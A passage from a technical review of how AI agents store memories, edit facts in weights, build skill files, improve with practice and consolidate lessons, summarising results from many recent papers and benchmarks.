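Deleting the old entry instead creates other risks. If the email about Brandt turns out to concern a different company, an assistant that has overwritten Falk's name cannot restore it. *MoM* (2026) criticizes memory systems that overwrite for this reason, and proposes keeping old values but marking them as superseded. *PACMI* (2026) also argues for preserving history, because outdated memories can still be useful. For example, someone may need to know who was in charge when Corvane signed last year's contract.

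Users may want a system to forget a fact. Goel and colleagues found that the best system in their comparison, MilaMem, carried out 47 percent of requests to forget something. Even when it succeeded, it only hid the entry from searches and kept it in a log. Three of the other systems never succeeded, partly because the tested versions could not act on such requests in ordinary language. The systems did worse on corrections, and none succeeded on more than 3.7 percent of them. The standard for corrections was strict, since it also required the system to change answers that depended on the corrected fact and to leave the old value out of its reply.

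### Facts that are found but not used

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes storing a record, retrieving it, reasoning with it and performing better as a result. A system can store and retrieve a record but fail to reason with it. In Goel and colleagues' tests, MilaMem retrieved relevant evidence for 99.6 percent of LongMemEval questions but answered only 73.2 percent correctly. Part of this gap arises because a question may need several pieces of evidence and the system may find only some of them.

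A test called STALE includes questions that take an outdated fact for granted, such as "Has Falk approved this month's order?" A good answer would point out that Falk has left. HippoRAG 2 found relevant evidence for 99 percent of STALE's questions overall, but handled these false assumptions correctly only 42 percent of the time. The version with the whole history in its context window did so 67.5 percent of the time. The answering model ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

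### Facts in the weights

Training can store a fact in the weights, so the model can use it without searching for it or taking up room in the context window. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that such knowledge may apply beyond the example it was learned from. In experiments, though, models often fail to apply it even to closely related questions.

The best-known case is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models failed to answer who had composed Abyssal Melodies. The researchers found the same pattern with real facts when they asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. GPT-4 named the parent 79 percent of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33 percent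 of the time when given the parent. A likely reason is that training on a sentence changes what the network predicts after the first name but has little effect on what it predicts after the second. Models can usually use a statement in both directions when it is in the context window.

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in the weights without a full round of training. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table. When the network reads "Corvane", the layer receives a vector *k* and produces *Wk*, where *W* is a matrix of weights. The method finds an output *v* that would lead the network to name Brandt, and then changes the matrix to

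*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, where *u*ᵀ*k* = 1

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* now gives *v*. The method chooses *u* to disturb the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

This procedure does not work out what else follows from the change. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked edited models questions that depend indirectly on the new fact, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit changes the prime minister. The models recalled the edited facts well but failed badly on the indirect questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found similar failures in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and got their best results by simply stating the new fact in the prompt.

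Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two routes in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) by giving a model the same invented information either in its context window or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. Overall, the model drew inferences such as reversals and simple deductions more flexibly from context, though fine-tuning did handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning generalized better when the researchers had a model reason about the information in context and added its inferences to the training data. Like the successful set-up in *MEME*, this method works out the consequences of a fact when storing it. For Corvane, the training data would include the new signing rule as well as the email.

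In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn an implanted fact as more than a memorized answer. They measured whether the fact affects related reasoning several steps away, whether the model keeps to it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activity resembles that for facts it learned in ordinary training. Simple prompting and ROME-style editing did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on many synthetic documents, all written as if the fact were true, often did well, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

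These results are compatible with Lampinen's. A model can draw flexible inferences from a statement in its prompt and still abandon that statement when a user disputes it. The appointment of a new chief executive contradicts no basic facts, so training on invented news reports, letters and meeting minutes about Brandt would probably work. But when Brandt leaves, the company would have to produce another set of documents and train the model again, whereas a database would need only one new entry.

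## Do agents get faster and more reliable at tasks they repeat?

Recording who runs Corvane in a database won't make the assistant faster at reconciling Corvane's invoices. People get faster at such tasks through practice, an effect psychologists have measured for about a century.

### Practice in people

The classic description is the power law of practice:

*T*(*N*) = *T*(1) × *N*^(−*a*)

Here *T*(1) is the time the first attempt takes, *T*(*N*) is the time for attempt number *N*, and *a* sets how quickly the learner improves. If a clerk's first batch of invoices takes 60 minutes and *a* is 0.3, the 10th batch takes about 30 minutes and the 100th about 15. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so most of the gain comes early.

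Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) challenged this law, arguing that individual learners follow an exponential curve, in which each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) attributes the power law to averaging across people. Suppose two clerks start with the same time, and one's time falls by 30 percent with every attempt while the other's falls by 3 percent. Their average falls by about a sixth between the first and second attempts, but by only 3 percent between the 20th and 21st, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to save. The average improves more slowly even though neither clerk's own rate has changed. For most of the tasks it covers, *Refining the Law of Practice* favours a delayed exponential, in which improvement is slow at first.

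Theories of automatization, the stage at which a skill no longer needs step-by-step deliberation, try to explain the speed-up that these formulas describe. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that a beginner has only facts about the skill and uses general-purpose rules to interpret them. This is slow, and beginners often talk themselves through the steps to keep the facts in mind. Practice then compiles the facts into "if-then" rules that act directly, partly by merging rules that run in sequence and partly by building facts into the rules that use them. For example, a clerk who used to look up whether a client's prices include tax now adds the tax as soon as the client's name appears. Each successful use also strengthens a rule, so it is selected faster, and further experience narrows the situations in which it applies.

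Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explained the same speed-up through memory. Every attempt leaves a separate memory trace, and performance becomes automatic when the person recalls an earlier answer instead of working it out. Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) illustrate this with an experiment in which people reported how many dots were in a picture. At first they had to count the dots, but after a lot of practice with the same pictures, they could recall the number.

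The two theories make different predictions about new material. A compiled rule should help with any invoice of the right kind, while stored answers should help only with familiar ones. Later work on Anderson's theory also gave examples a role, but at the start of practice rather than the end. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) described learners who begin by copying a worked example and stop consulting it once practice has produced a general rule. In both theories, the practised person skips steps that a beginner has to think through.

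### Practice in agents

By the same standard, an agent has improved if its next attempt takes fewer steps, uses fewer tokens and contains fewer errors, without longer instructions. Instruction length matters because a model has to process its instructions every time. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents an agent of that name and compares it with three others after heavy use, all with the same 20 skills installed. When a user typed only "Hello", the model in GenericAgent received a prompt of 2,298 tokens, while the other three prompts, including their standard instructions, ran from about 23,000 to 43,000.

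Li (2026) points out in *PreAct* that most agent benchmarks count successes but don't measure the resources an agent uses when it repeats a success. A success rate can also rise because the agent makes more attempts. In *SEAR* (2026), agents that control robots did learn from experience, but simpler explanations accounted for part of their improvement. For example, when the model tended to succeed early, three short attempts did as well as one long session.

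*GenericAgent* provides the clearest practice curve. Its agent did nine versions of a research job on the code-hosting site GitHub, one per round. It explored freely in the first round, followed and revised its own written procedure in rounds two to five, and used code from round six onward.

| Round | Method | Time | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration | 7 min 30 s | 32 | 222,203 |
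| 2 | Written procedure | 4 min 19 s | 12 | 66,341 |
| 5 | Written procedure | 2 min 50 s | 7 | 35,536 |
| 6 | Code | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 25,762 |
| 9 | Code | 1 min 38 s | 5 | 23,010 |

As with people, the largest gains came first. These figures come from a single series of runs and measure resources used, not the quality of the research. In a broader test, the agent did eight web tasks three times each, and its later runs used 79 percent fewer tokens overall than its first runs. OpenClaw, a rival system using the same model, showed no such trend, so the saving depended on the harness. On one task, OpenClaw's three runs used 1.37, 2.33 and 2.13 million tokens.

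Reliability can improve too. *Synergy* (2026) follows an agent as it gathers experience on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent's success rate rose from 63.0 to 82.6 percent with one model and from 60.8 to 83.0 percent with another. More than 70 percent of the gain came by the fifth round, after which the success rate levelled off. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a smaller improvement on household tasks. After the agent edited itself, it completed 45.2 percent of tasks within 50 steps, up from 41.6 percent. It also wasted fewer steps and wrote shorter replies.

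### From Voyager to skill files

Agents usually keep what they gain from practice in a skill library. An early example was Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft. It used a language model to write a short program for a task such as making a tool, ran the program in the game and revised it if it failed. Once the program worked, Voyager stored it with a description. For later tasks, it searched the descriptions and gave the model the most relevant programs, which the model could call or build into larger ones.

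Many current agents store skills mainly as prose. A skill file contains a name and a short description, then the steps and the knowledge they require, and scripts can accompany it. After finishing a job, the agent reviews what happened and writes the file. In a later session, the harness shows the model the names and descriptions of the available skills. If the model selects one as relevant, it loads the full text into its context window and follows the steps. Anthropic introduced this format in 2025. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms including Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI's Codex have since adopted it.

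Such files can work better than a record of the same experience. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents either a skill or a cleaned-up log, both made from the same earlier runs. The skill raised success by about six percentage points more than the log did. In a sample of runs the researchers examined, skills mostly steadied the procedure, by fixing the order of steps or prompting a check, and supplied a missing fact in only 4.5 percent of cases.

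Results also depended on whether the earlier runs had succeeded. On one set of command-line jobs, Codex succeeded 59 percent of the time with no earlier experience, 75 percent with a skill based on five successful runs, and 52 percent with a skill based on five failed runs.

### How well agents write their own skills

Zhong and colleagues built SkillLearnBench to test whether agents can write skills that work on new cases. It has 20 tasks across 15 sub-domains, including filling in court forms, repairing security bugs and planning trips. Each task comes in several versions with different data, for a total of 100 versions. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could not reliably do on its own but could do with instructions written by people.

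Six models wrote skills from a task description and one example, using four methods:

- One-Shot writes the skill in a single pass.
- Self Feedback tries the skill out, reviews the attempt and revises the text.
- Teacher Feedback lets the model question a teacher after each failure. The teacher can see the human-written skill but gives only hints.
- Skill Creator follows a fixed routine of analysis, writing and automated checks.

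Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted every version of each task with the resulting skills. Because the model stayed the same, differences in the results mainly reflect the skills. It passed 10.2 percent of the time with no skill and 74.5 percent with human-written ones. Self Feedback averaged 31.1 percent, One-Shot 30.4, Teacher Feedback 27.5 and Skill Creator 27.3, so the best method closed about a third of the gap between no skill and human-written skills. The methods also reduced token use. Self Feedback cut it from 727,000 to 390,000 per attempt, though most of those attempts still failed.

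Each of the four methods came first with at least one of the six models, and their average accuracies are too close to rank given how much accuracy varied between repeated trials. Results also depended on the kind of work. Self Feedback raised accuracy from zero to 54 percent on office tasks such as forms and offer letters, but lowered it from 17 to 4 percent on a small group of file-handling and simulation tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a rigid skill does harm when a task does not fit its template.

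Larger models did not reliably write better skills. Averaged over the four methods, skills by Claude Opus 4.6 led to 31.0 percent accuracy and skills by the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 to 31.1. Google's mid-sized and large Gemini models also tied, although the smallest model in each family did worse. One task was to find an earthquake's distance from the edge of a tectonic plate. Opus wrote the Pacific plate and one map projection into its skill, which failed on versions of the task that needed a different plate or projection. Sonnet's skill searched the data for the right column and included fallbacks.

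More practice did not always help either. In a four-round extension on office tasks, accuracy under Self Feedback rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, while under Teacher Feedback it kept rising. Showing the One-Shot method five examples instead of one lowered accuracy from 57 to 28 percent, probably because the model wrote a vaguer skill to cover them all. Drawing a general lesson from many cases is a different ability, which Continual Learning Bench is designed to test. SkillLearnBench mostly measures how well a model writes a manual after very little experience, so its scores are weak evidence about what a hundred rounds of corrected practice could achieve.

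### Skills for the wrong task

A good skill is useful only if the agent applies it to the right task. For *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and made suitable ones gradually harder for agents to find. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed (%) |
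|---|---|
| Human-written for the task, with orders to load them all | 55.4 |
| The same skills, with the agent choosing which to load | 51.2 |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
| Search of the whole collection, including the human-written skills | 40.1 |
| Search of the collection without the human-written skills | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

Agents often overlook the skills they need. When free to choose, Claude loaded all the relevant skills in only 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when distracting skills were also present. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports that in libraries of 10 to 30 skills, most failures were runs where the agent used no skill, and that agents rarely picked a wrong one.

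Loading an unsuitable skill can make an agent fail, but the harm is usually limited. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes an agent shopping on Amazon that lost track of the size it was meant to buy because of a rule about checking playback on Spotify. It succeeded once the researchers hid the rule. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), loading a similar but wrong skill lowered success from 81.4 to 78.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The wrong skill turned a right answer into a wrong one on 12 of 199 tasks, and six of those errors persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. A related skill can still contain a useful procedure. Jiang and colleagues found that success stayed stable as the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, although the intended skills fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent of those used.

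Agents do much worse with a whole skill library loaded than with a few retrieved skills. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that look up economic data on live websites. They succeeded 28.1 percent of the time with no skills, 28.3 percent with five retrieved skills and 11.4 percent with the whole library of 50. The five retrieved skills raised success from 44 to 48 percent on tasks closely related to those that had produced the library, but lowered it slightly on the rest.

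Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, isolated the effect of applying a skill too widely. Their agent repaired programs with several recurring kinds of bug and wrote a skill from its experience. An agent that learned nothing scored 0.775 on average. Using the new skill on every kind of bug lowered the score to 0.713, while restricting it to the kind it came from raised the score to 0.816. In Anderson's theory, people gradually learn such restrictions through practice. This test supplied them by labeling each task with its kind of bug, but invoices don't come labeled with the procedure they need.

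### A manual or a habit?

Each time a model uses a skill file, even the hundredth time, it has to find the file, read it and work out how each line applies to the current job. A clerk who follows a manual, by contrast, stops needing it after a few months. In Anderson's terms, the skill stays at the first stage, where general-purpose abilities interpret stated facts. An agent can improve by rewriting the file, as GenericAgent did between its second and fifth rounds, but using the file does not make the model more practised.

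Agents can get faster at repeated tasks by saving their actions as code. In Li's system, PreAct, an agent completes a job on a computer or phone once and then compiles its actions into a small program. To add a contact, for example, the program checks that the form is open, types the first name, checks that the next field is visible and continues. The name and number are inputs, so the program works for any contact. It runs 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent and needs no model calls at each step. If a check fails, the agent takes over.

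This comes close to Anderson's compiled rules. Simpler systems that record and replay a series of actions are closer to Logan's stored instances. Voyager's programs also ran as code, but a model still had to choose and call them.

Some of PreAct's compiled programs ran to the last step without completing the job, for instance saving a contact form without the name. The system reran each new program from a clean start and kept it only if an independent evaluator confirmed success. Without that check, repeated runs got worse as faulty programs accumulated. Benchmarks come with such an evaluator, but an accounts office might have to build one. The programs also don't carry over to other kinds of task. A script that matches payments to invoices in a fixed format cannot decide whether an odd-looking invoice is a duplicate or a new order.

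Agents also rarely include code in their skills unprompted. In SkillLearnBench, at least 98.9 percent of each method's skills contained only instructions, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

Training before release can make skills automatic even when they are too varied to script. Hou and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, often graded by automatic checks, as a regular part of training large models now. A model that has repaired thousands of programs in training may run the tests after each change without needing an instruction in a file. A developer can train one model and give every user the skill at once, whereas each new clerk has to practise.

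This practice covers only work that the developer anticipated and could grade. It can make an assistant good at reconciling invoices in general, but it can't teach the assistant the undocumented habits of one company's billing department. Once the developer freezes the weights, the model doesn't improve however many batches of that department's invoices it processes. Reinforcement learning from live use could in principle fill this gap, if the work produced clear enough feedback. For now, an assistant can use general skill from its training and write scripts for the company's fixed formats. For work that is specific to the company but too variable to script, it has to read its notes each time.

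## Can agents turn past experience into general lessons?

The accounts assistant could keep a separate note on each of its sixty billing disputes, or write one line recording that most of them began with a late change to an order. That line helps even with a client who has never complained, because the assistant can ask for written confirmation of any late change. Agents with frozen weights have to do this consolidation in text.

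### From an episode to a lesson

Text-based consolidation usually takes five steps. The harness first records an episode, including the request, the agent's actions and the result. Suppose Corvane orders 200 chairs, adds 40 more a week later, and then refuses to pay for the extra 40. A model reads the record, reflects on what went wrong, and finds that nobody had confirmed the price of the extra chairs. It then writes a lesson. "Confirm chair prices with Corvane" would be too narrow to help with other clients, and "check every invoice carefully" would be too broad to change anything. Next, the model merges the new lesson with earlier ones, perhaps by dropping a duplicate, qualifying an old rule or settling a contradiction. When a similar job comes up, the harness retrieves the lesson and puts it in the context window.

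*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, one of the best-known systems of this kind. ACE divides the work among three agents. The Generator attempts tasks using a "playbook" of lessons. The Reflector extracts new lessons from the successes and failures. The Curator adds these to the playbook as separate bullet points, each with an identifier and a record of how helpful it has been. The system removes near-duplicates as the playbook grows.

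ACE uses separate bullet points so that no model has to rewrite the whole playbook. In some earlier systems, a model read all its notes after each task and wrote a new version. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, one such system had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes and had an accuracy of 66.7 percent. A single rewrite then cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent. *Agentic Context Engineering* calls this context collapse and links it to a broader tendency of such methods to drift towards short, generic instructions.

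Rewriting can also lose detail gradually. If each rewrite preserved 98 percent of the details, only about 30 percent would remain after 60 rewrites. The model could not recover the rest, because it would base each version only on the one before. In ACE, a bullet point stays the same word for word unless an agent edits it.

A list of lessons can grow without becoming more general. An agent that handles sixty disputes could write sixty accurate bullet points without stating the pattern behind them. In the main runs of the code-repair test by Cheng and colleagues, each of the 63 lessons the system accepted added a new entry for one kind of bug, and none refined an existing entry.

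*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hippocam, a system designed to produce general notes without losing the details. Hippocam replaces older messages with summaries and later summarizes those summaries, so unused experience becomes increasingly abstract. It still stores the original messages, and the agent can open a summary to see what it was based on. When the agent reuses an old lesson, the next summary combines that lesson with the new result. The design resembles the fast and slow stores of complementary learning systems theory, except that both stores are text.

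In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave agents a stream of diagnosis and software-tool questions, with the correct answer after each attempt. The same model scored 69.0 percent with no added memory, 75.0 with ACE and 81.7 with Hippocam. In another, agents practised household tasks in a text-based simulation, then had to apply the lessons to simulated science experiments without adding new ones. Hippocam's agents got 78.9 percent of the way through the experiments on average and ACE's 62.7, while none of the five other systems exceeded 53.3. ACE tied with Hippocam for the best score on the household tasks but did very badly on several tests of recalling details from long histories.

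### Measuring what experience adds

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to separate learning from general ability. It has 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that a model cannot know from its training and has to infer as it works. Two or three experts in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help in solving them.

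In the database sequence, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score for a correct answer is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. A wrong answer scores zero. An agent that has worked out the price units should need fewer queries the next time a question involves prices.

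Each system goes through the problems in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps its history from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, the researchers reset it before every problem. They then calculate the normalized gain:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose a system averages 0.52 with its history and 0.40 without it, out of a maximum of 1. Its history added 0.12 out of a possible 0.60, so its gain is 20 percent. Comparing the system's scores with and without its history prevents a strong model from getting credit for problems it could have solved anyway. Dividing by the possible improvement keeps a system that starts near the maximum from looking like a poor learner.

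The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain history, gained 25.4 percent. Plain history means that the whole record of earlier problems stayed in the model's context window. With a notepad that it updated itself, Sonnet gained 18.2 percent. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 percent and cost $62.80 per full run, more than any other system. The gains in the table come from applying the gain formula to the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each sequence.

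| Sequence (number of problems) | What the agent can learn | Plain history, Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 (%) | ACE, GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales (12) | Growth rates shared by groups of products and cities | 71 | 75 | 13 |
| Querying a database (40) | Table layout, units and gaps in the data | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Monitoring radio channels (90) | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24 | 23 | 0 |
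| Fixing bugs in two codebases (19) | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23 | 8 | 18 |
| Estimating survival from five medical studies (20) | Traits that predict survival across studies | 7 | 16 | 13 |
| Playing poker (120) | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3 | −25 | 0 |
| Average | | 25.4 | 18.2 | 8.6 |

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of learning. An agent can improve on the radio and database sequences mainly by remembering facts, such as a channel's frequency or a column's meaning. Finding a common pattern in five differently biased medical studies is much closer to consolidation, and the best system gained little on that task. The sales sequence also requires a general pattern, and Sonnet did very well on it. But agents could save data and code between problems in that sequence, so they could fit a statistical model to a growing set of sales records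 without having to put the pattern into words.

Poker accounts for more than half of the gap between Sonnet's two set-ups. Over 120 hands, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) with no memory and about 115 with its notepad, which shows that notes can make an agent perform much worse than it would without them. One possible reason is that the opponent's style changes four times, and a lesson such as "bet heavily, because this player never folds" could lose heavily against a player who behaves differently. The totals do not show whether this happened.

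GPT-5.4 allows a fairer comparison of memory designs because it was tested with several. It gained 20.1 percent with plain history, 20.2 with Mem0, 8.6 with ACE and 7.8 with the notepad. Mem0's extracted facts therefore worked as well as the full record, at about the same cost. The uncertainty is large, at plus or minus nine points for plain history. The current leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page also differs somewhat from the paper. It lists Sonnet with plain history and Claude Code both at 24.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 with the notepad at 15.6 percent, twice the paper's figure. ACE is near the bottom in both the leaderboard and the paper.

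Plain history involves no lasting consolidation. The model rereads the complete record and works out the pattern again for each new problem. A fair test of what the assistant learned from its sixty disputes would remove the records, and then nothing would remain. The benchmark's main result is therefore that these models usually generalize better from full records than from their own summaries, as long as the records fit in the context window. An accounts assistant's correspondence would eventually exceed that window after several years.

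It is also hard to judge how low 25.4 percent is. A perfect score would require answering every question in the database sequence without an exploratory query and fixing every bug in the bug-fix tasks in one step. No learner could do that reliably, so the highest achievable score is below 100 percent. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, is still working on human scores for some of the sequences.

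### When an old lesson becomes wrong

Halfway through the database sequence, the researchers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. They split the dates of some reviews into separate year and month columns and delete 30 percent of the original values. They also rename an outdated table and remove some of its rows. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier may get an error message, which reveals the problem. But if it queries the old price column, the database returns a plausible number that is now wrong.

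In an August 2026 talk, published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explained that the agent is warned that a migration has taken place and gets feedback when its answers are wrong. It has to decide which of its beliefs still hold. The researchers often saw agents keep early, incorrect beliefs despite this feedback.

They divided each system's total gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the part of the gain from the first problem after each change in conditions, when only earlier experience can help. Plasticity is the part from the problems that follow, when the agent has already had some feedback on the new conditions.

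Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain history had almost no stability, so nearly all of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The stability scores are based on very few problems. In the database sequence, they count only the first question and the first one after the migration, and the agent has no history to draw on for the first question. Even perfect retention could add only a few percentage points to the total. The scores are useful for comparing systems, but a low score does not mean a system forgot most of what it knew.

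In the sales sequence, for example, an agent let the latest result override everything it had seen before. It decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years. In the medical sequence, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the current study did not measure the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured those traits, and the agent's notes covered them, but the agent decided that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimates.

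Asawa suggested one possible reason why plain history can beat notes that an agent edits: once a model has written down a conclusion, it may treat it as settled and have more trouble revising it when new information arrives. Asawa offered this as an intuition and had not tested it. It fits the poker result, but the benchmark's most stable system also used a notepad, so treating written conclusions as settled may also help an agent retain lessons.

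The benchmark's sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems, while an employee handles thousands. Asawa suggested that plain history might do worse over longer periods. The researchers also tested only systems that store text, not any that learn by updating their weights, so the results do not show whether consolidation in the weights would work better.

### Did the lessons help, or just having notes?

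A positive gain shows that history helped, but not necessarily because of the lessons in it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents memory cards from earlier research tasks. On four energy-related tasks, cards that matched the task raised Sonnet's score by 14.7 points over having no memory, and shuffled cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. The gains did not depend on having the right cards. Examples of earlier work might, for instance, have prompted the agents to be more thorough. Four tasks is a small sample, but few other benchmarks include this check.

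The choice of tasks matters just as much. *AgentCL*, which Yiheng Shu and colleagues published in June 2026, compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language problems. In a "naive" sequence, earlier tasks may or may not help with later ones. In a "compositional" sequence, earlier tasks provide evidence, partial solutions or ways of working that agents can reuse. The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the compositional sequences separated them more clearly. A benchmark of unrelated problems can therefore make even a good memory system look useless. To prevent bad lessons, Shu and colleagues also built a memory system that filters out unreliable experiences before it consolidates the rest.

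*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work with two harnesses and several memory systems. Every memory set-up did better than no memory. Adding a specialized memory system to a harness was less reliable, and in 11 of 50 comparisons it did worse than the harness's built-in memory.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is much closer to real office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips contain an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes in newer versions, uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. Agents keep their memories and skill files throughout, but their weights do not change.

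The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of all levels with one submission per level. When it could read feedback on a failed submission and try once more, it passed 47.7 percent. The median improvement across the systems was 5.3 percentage points.

Neither figure isolates what the agents learned from earlier levels. The improvement combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt, and *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring retained knowledge would require another run with each agent's memory reset before every task. Opus 5 completed all five levels in only 23.3 percent of tasks, but this could reflect the difficulty of passing every level rather than a failure to build on experience. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75 percent chance of passing each level would complete about 24 percent. Later levels also have longer marking checklists.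 The exam is good evidence about how well agents handle long, connected assignments, but Continual Learning Bench provides better evidence about learning because it includes the run without history.

### Are better models closing the gap?

The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard doesn't yet include the results needed to answer this. In late 2026, Snorkel AI still listed only the 12 systems from the original paper, although its leaderboards for other benchmarks included newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Among the older systems, larger models did not always learn better. With plain history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

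Newer models have shown more promising results elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic reported testing Claude Fable 5 on *Slay the Spire*, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting enemies. Access to persistent files improved Fable's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's, and Fable reached the final act three times as often. Both models had file-based memory, so the difference suggests that Fable wrote better notes or made better use of them. However, Anthropic gave no underlying scores in its announcement, so even Fable's improvement could be small.

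The research group Epoch AI has studied a similar question over several months using a little-known board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. An agent plays the opening part of the game repeatedly, keeps notes, and tries to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible in its final playthroughs. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The agents repeated the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. An expert's written advice helped them complete only two to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. A more detailed guide later helped more.

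Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page compares an agent's best score in two playthroughs after eight practice games with its best score in two without practice. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch AI attributes the change to better note-taking by more capable models. But it had also revised its instructions and added an option for several agents to work together, which may explain part of the improvement.

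An outside audit in July had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted. The later gains therefore came without a curator, a playbook or any other procedure for consolidation. *ContinualSkillBench* similarly found that stronger models benefit more reliably than weaker ones from maintaining their own skills.

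Better models appear to learn more from ordinary notes, without a new memory design. It is less clear how general their lessons are. Every playthrough of *Earthborne Rangers* covers the same five days, so an agent could improve by writing down where particular objectives are, which takes only factual memory. *Slay the Spire* deals different cards and enemies each time, so notes about one game are less useful in the next unless the model has drawn a broader lesson from them. Anthropic's *Slay the Spire* result is therefore more relevant to consolidation, although Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* result is better documented.

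## Can systems learn from feedback that is rare, late or unclear?

An agent has to know how its work turned out to learn from it. Benchmarks usually give it the result soon after each task, but the accounts assistant has to wait for the auditor's annual report.

Feedback can be difficult to learn from for three reasons. It is rare when there are few outcomes, late when a long time passes between a decision and its result, and unclear when the result doesn't show which decision was responsible. These difficulties don't always occur together. A user who clicks "thumbs down" after every bad reply gives frequent and prompt feedback, but the click doesn't show whether the problem was a wrong figure or a rude tone. A forecast that Corvane will pay by the end of June gets its feedback late, but the result is easy to interpret. Unclear feedback makes credit assignment necessary, and delay makes it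 harder because more decisions accumulate before the result arrives.

### From an outcome to an update

Reinforcement learning can change a model's weights without anyone finding out what caused the outcome. Suppose a model writes four payment reminders to similar clients, and a program scores each one 1 if the client pays within a week and 0 if not. One reminder works, so the average score is 0.25. The successful reminder is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. For every token the model wrote, the program then changes the weights θ by

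Δθ = η × *A* × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the probability the model gave the token, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the token more likely. *A* is the reminder's score relative to the average, and η sets the size of the step. Every token in the successful reminder becomes more likely, including those in any clumsy opening, and every token in the other three becomes slightly less likely.

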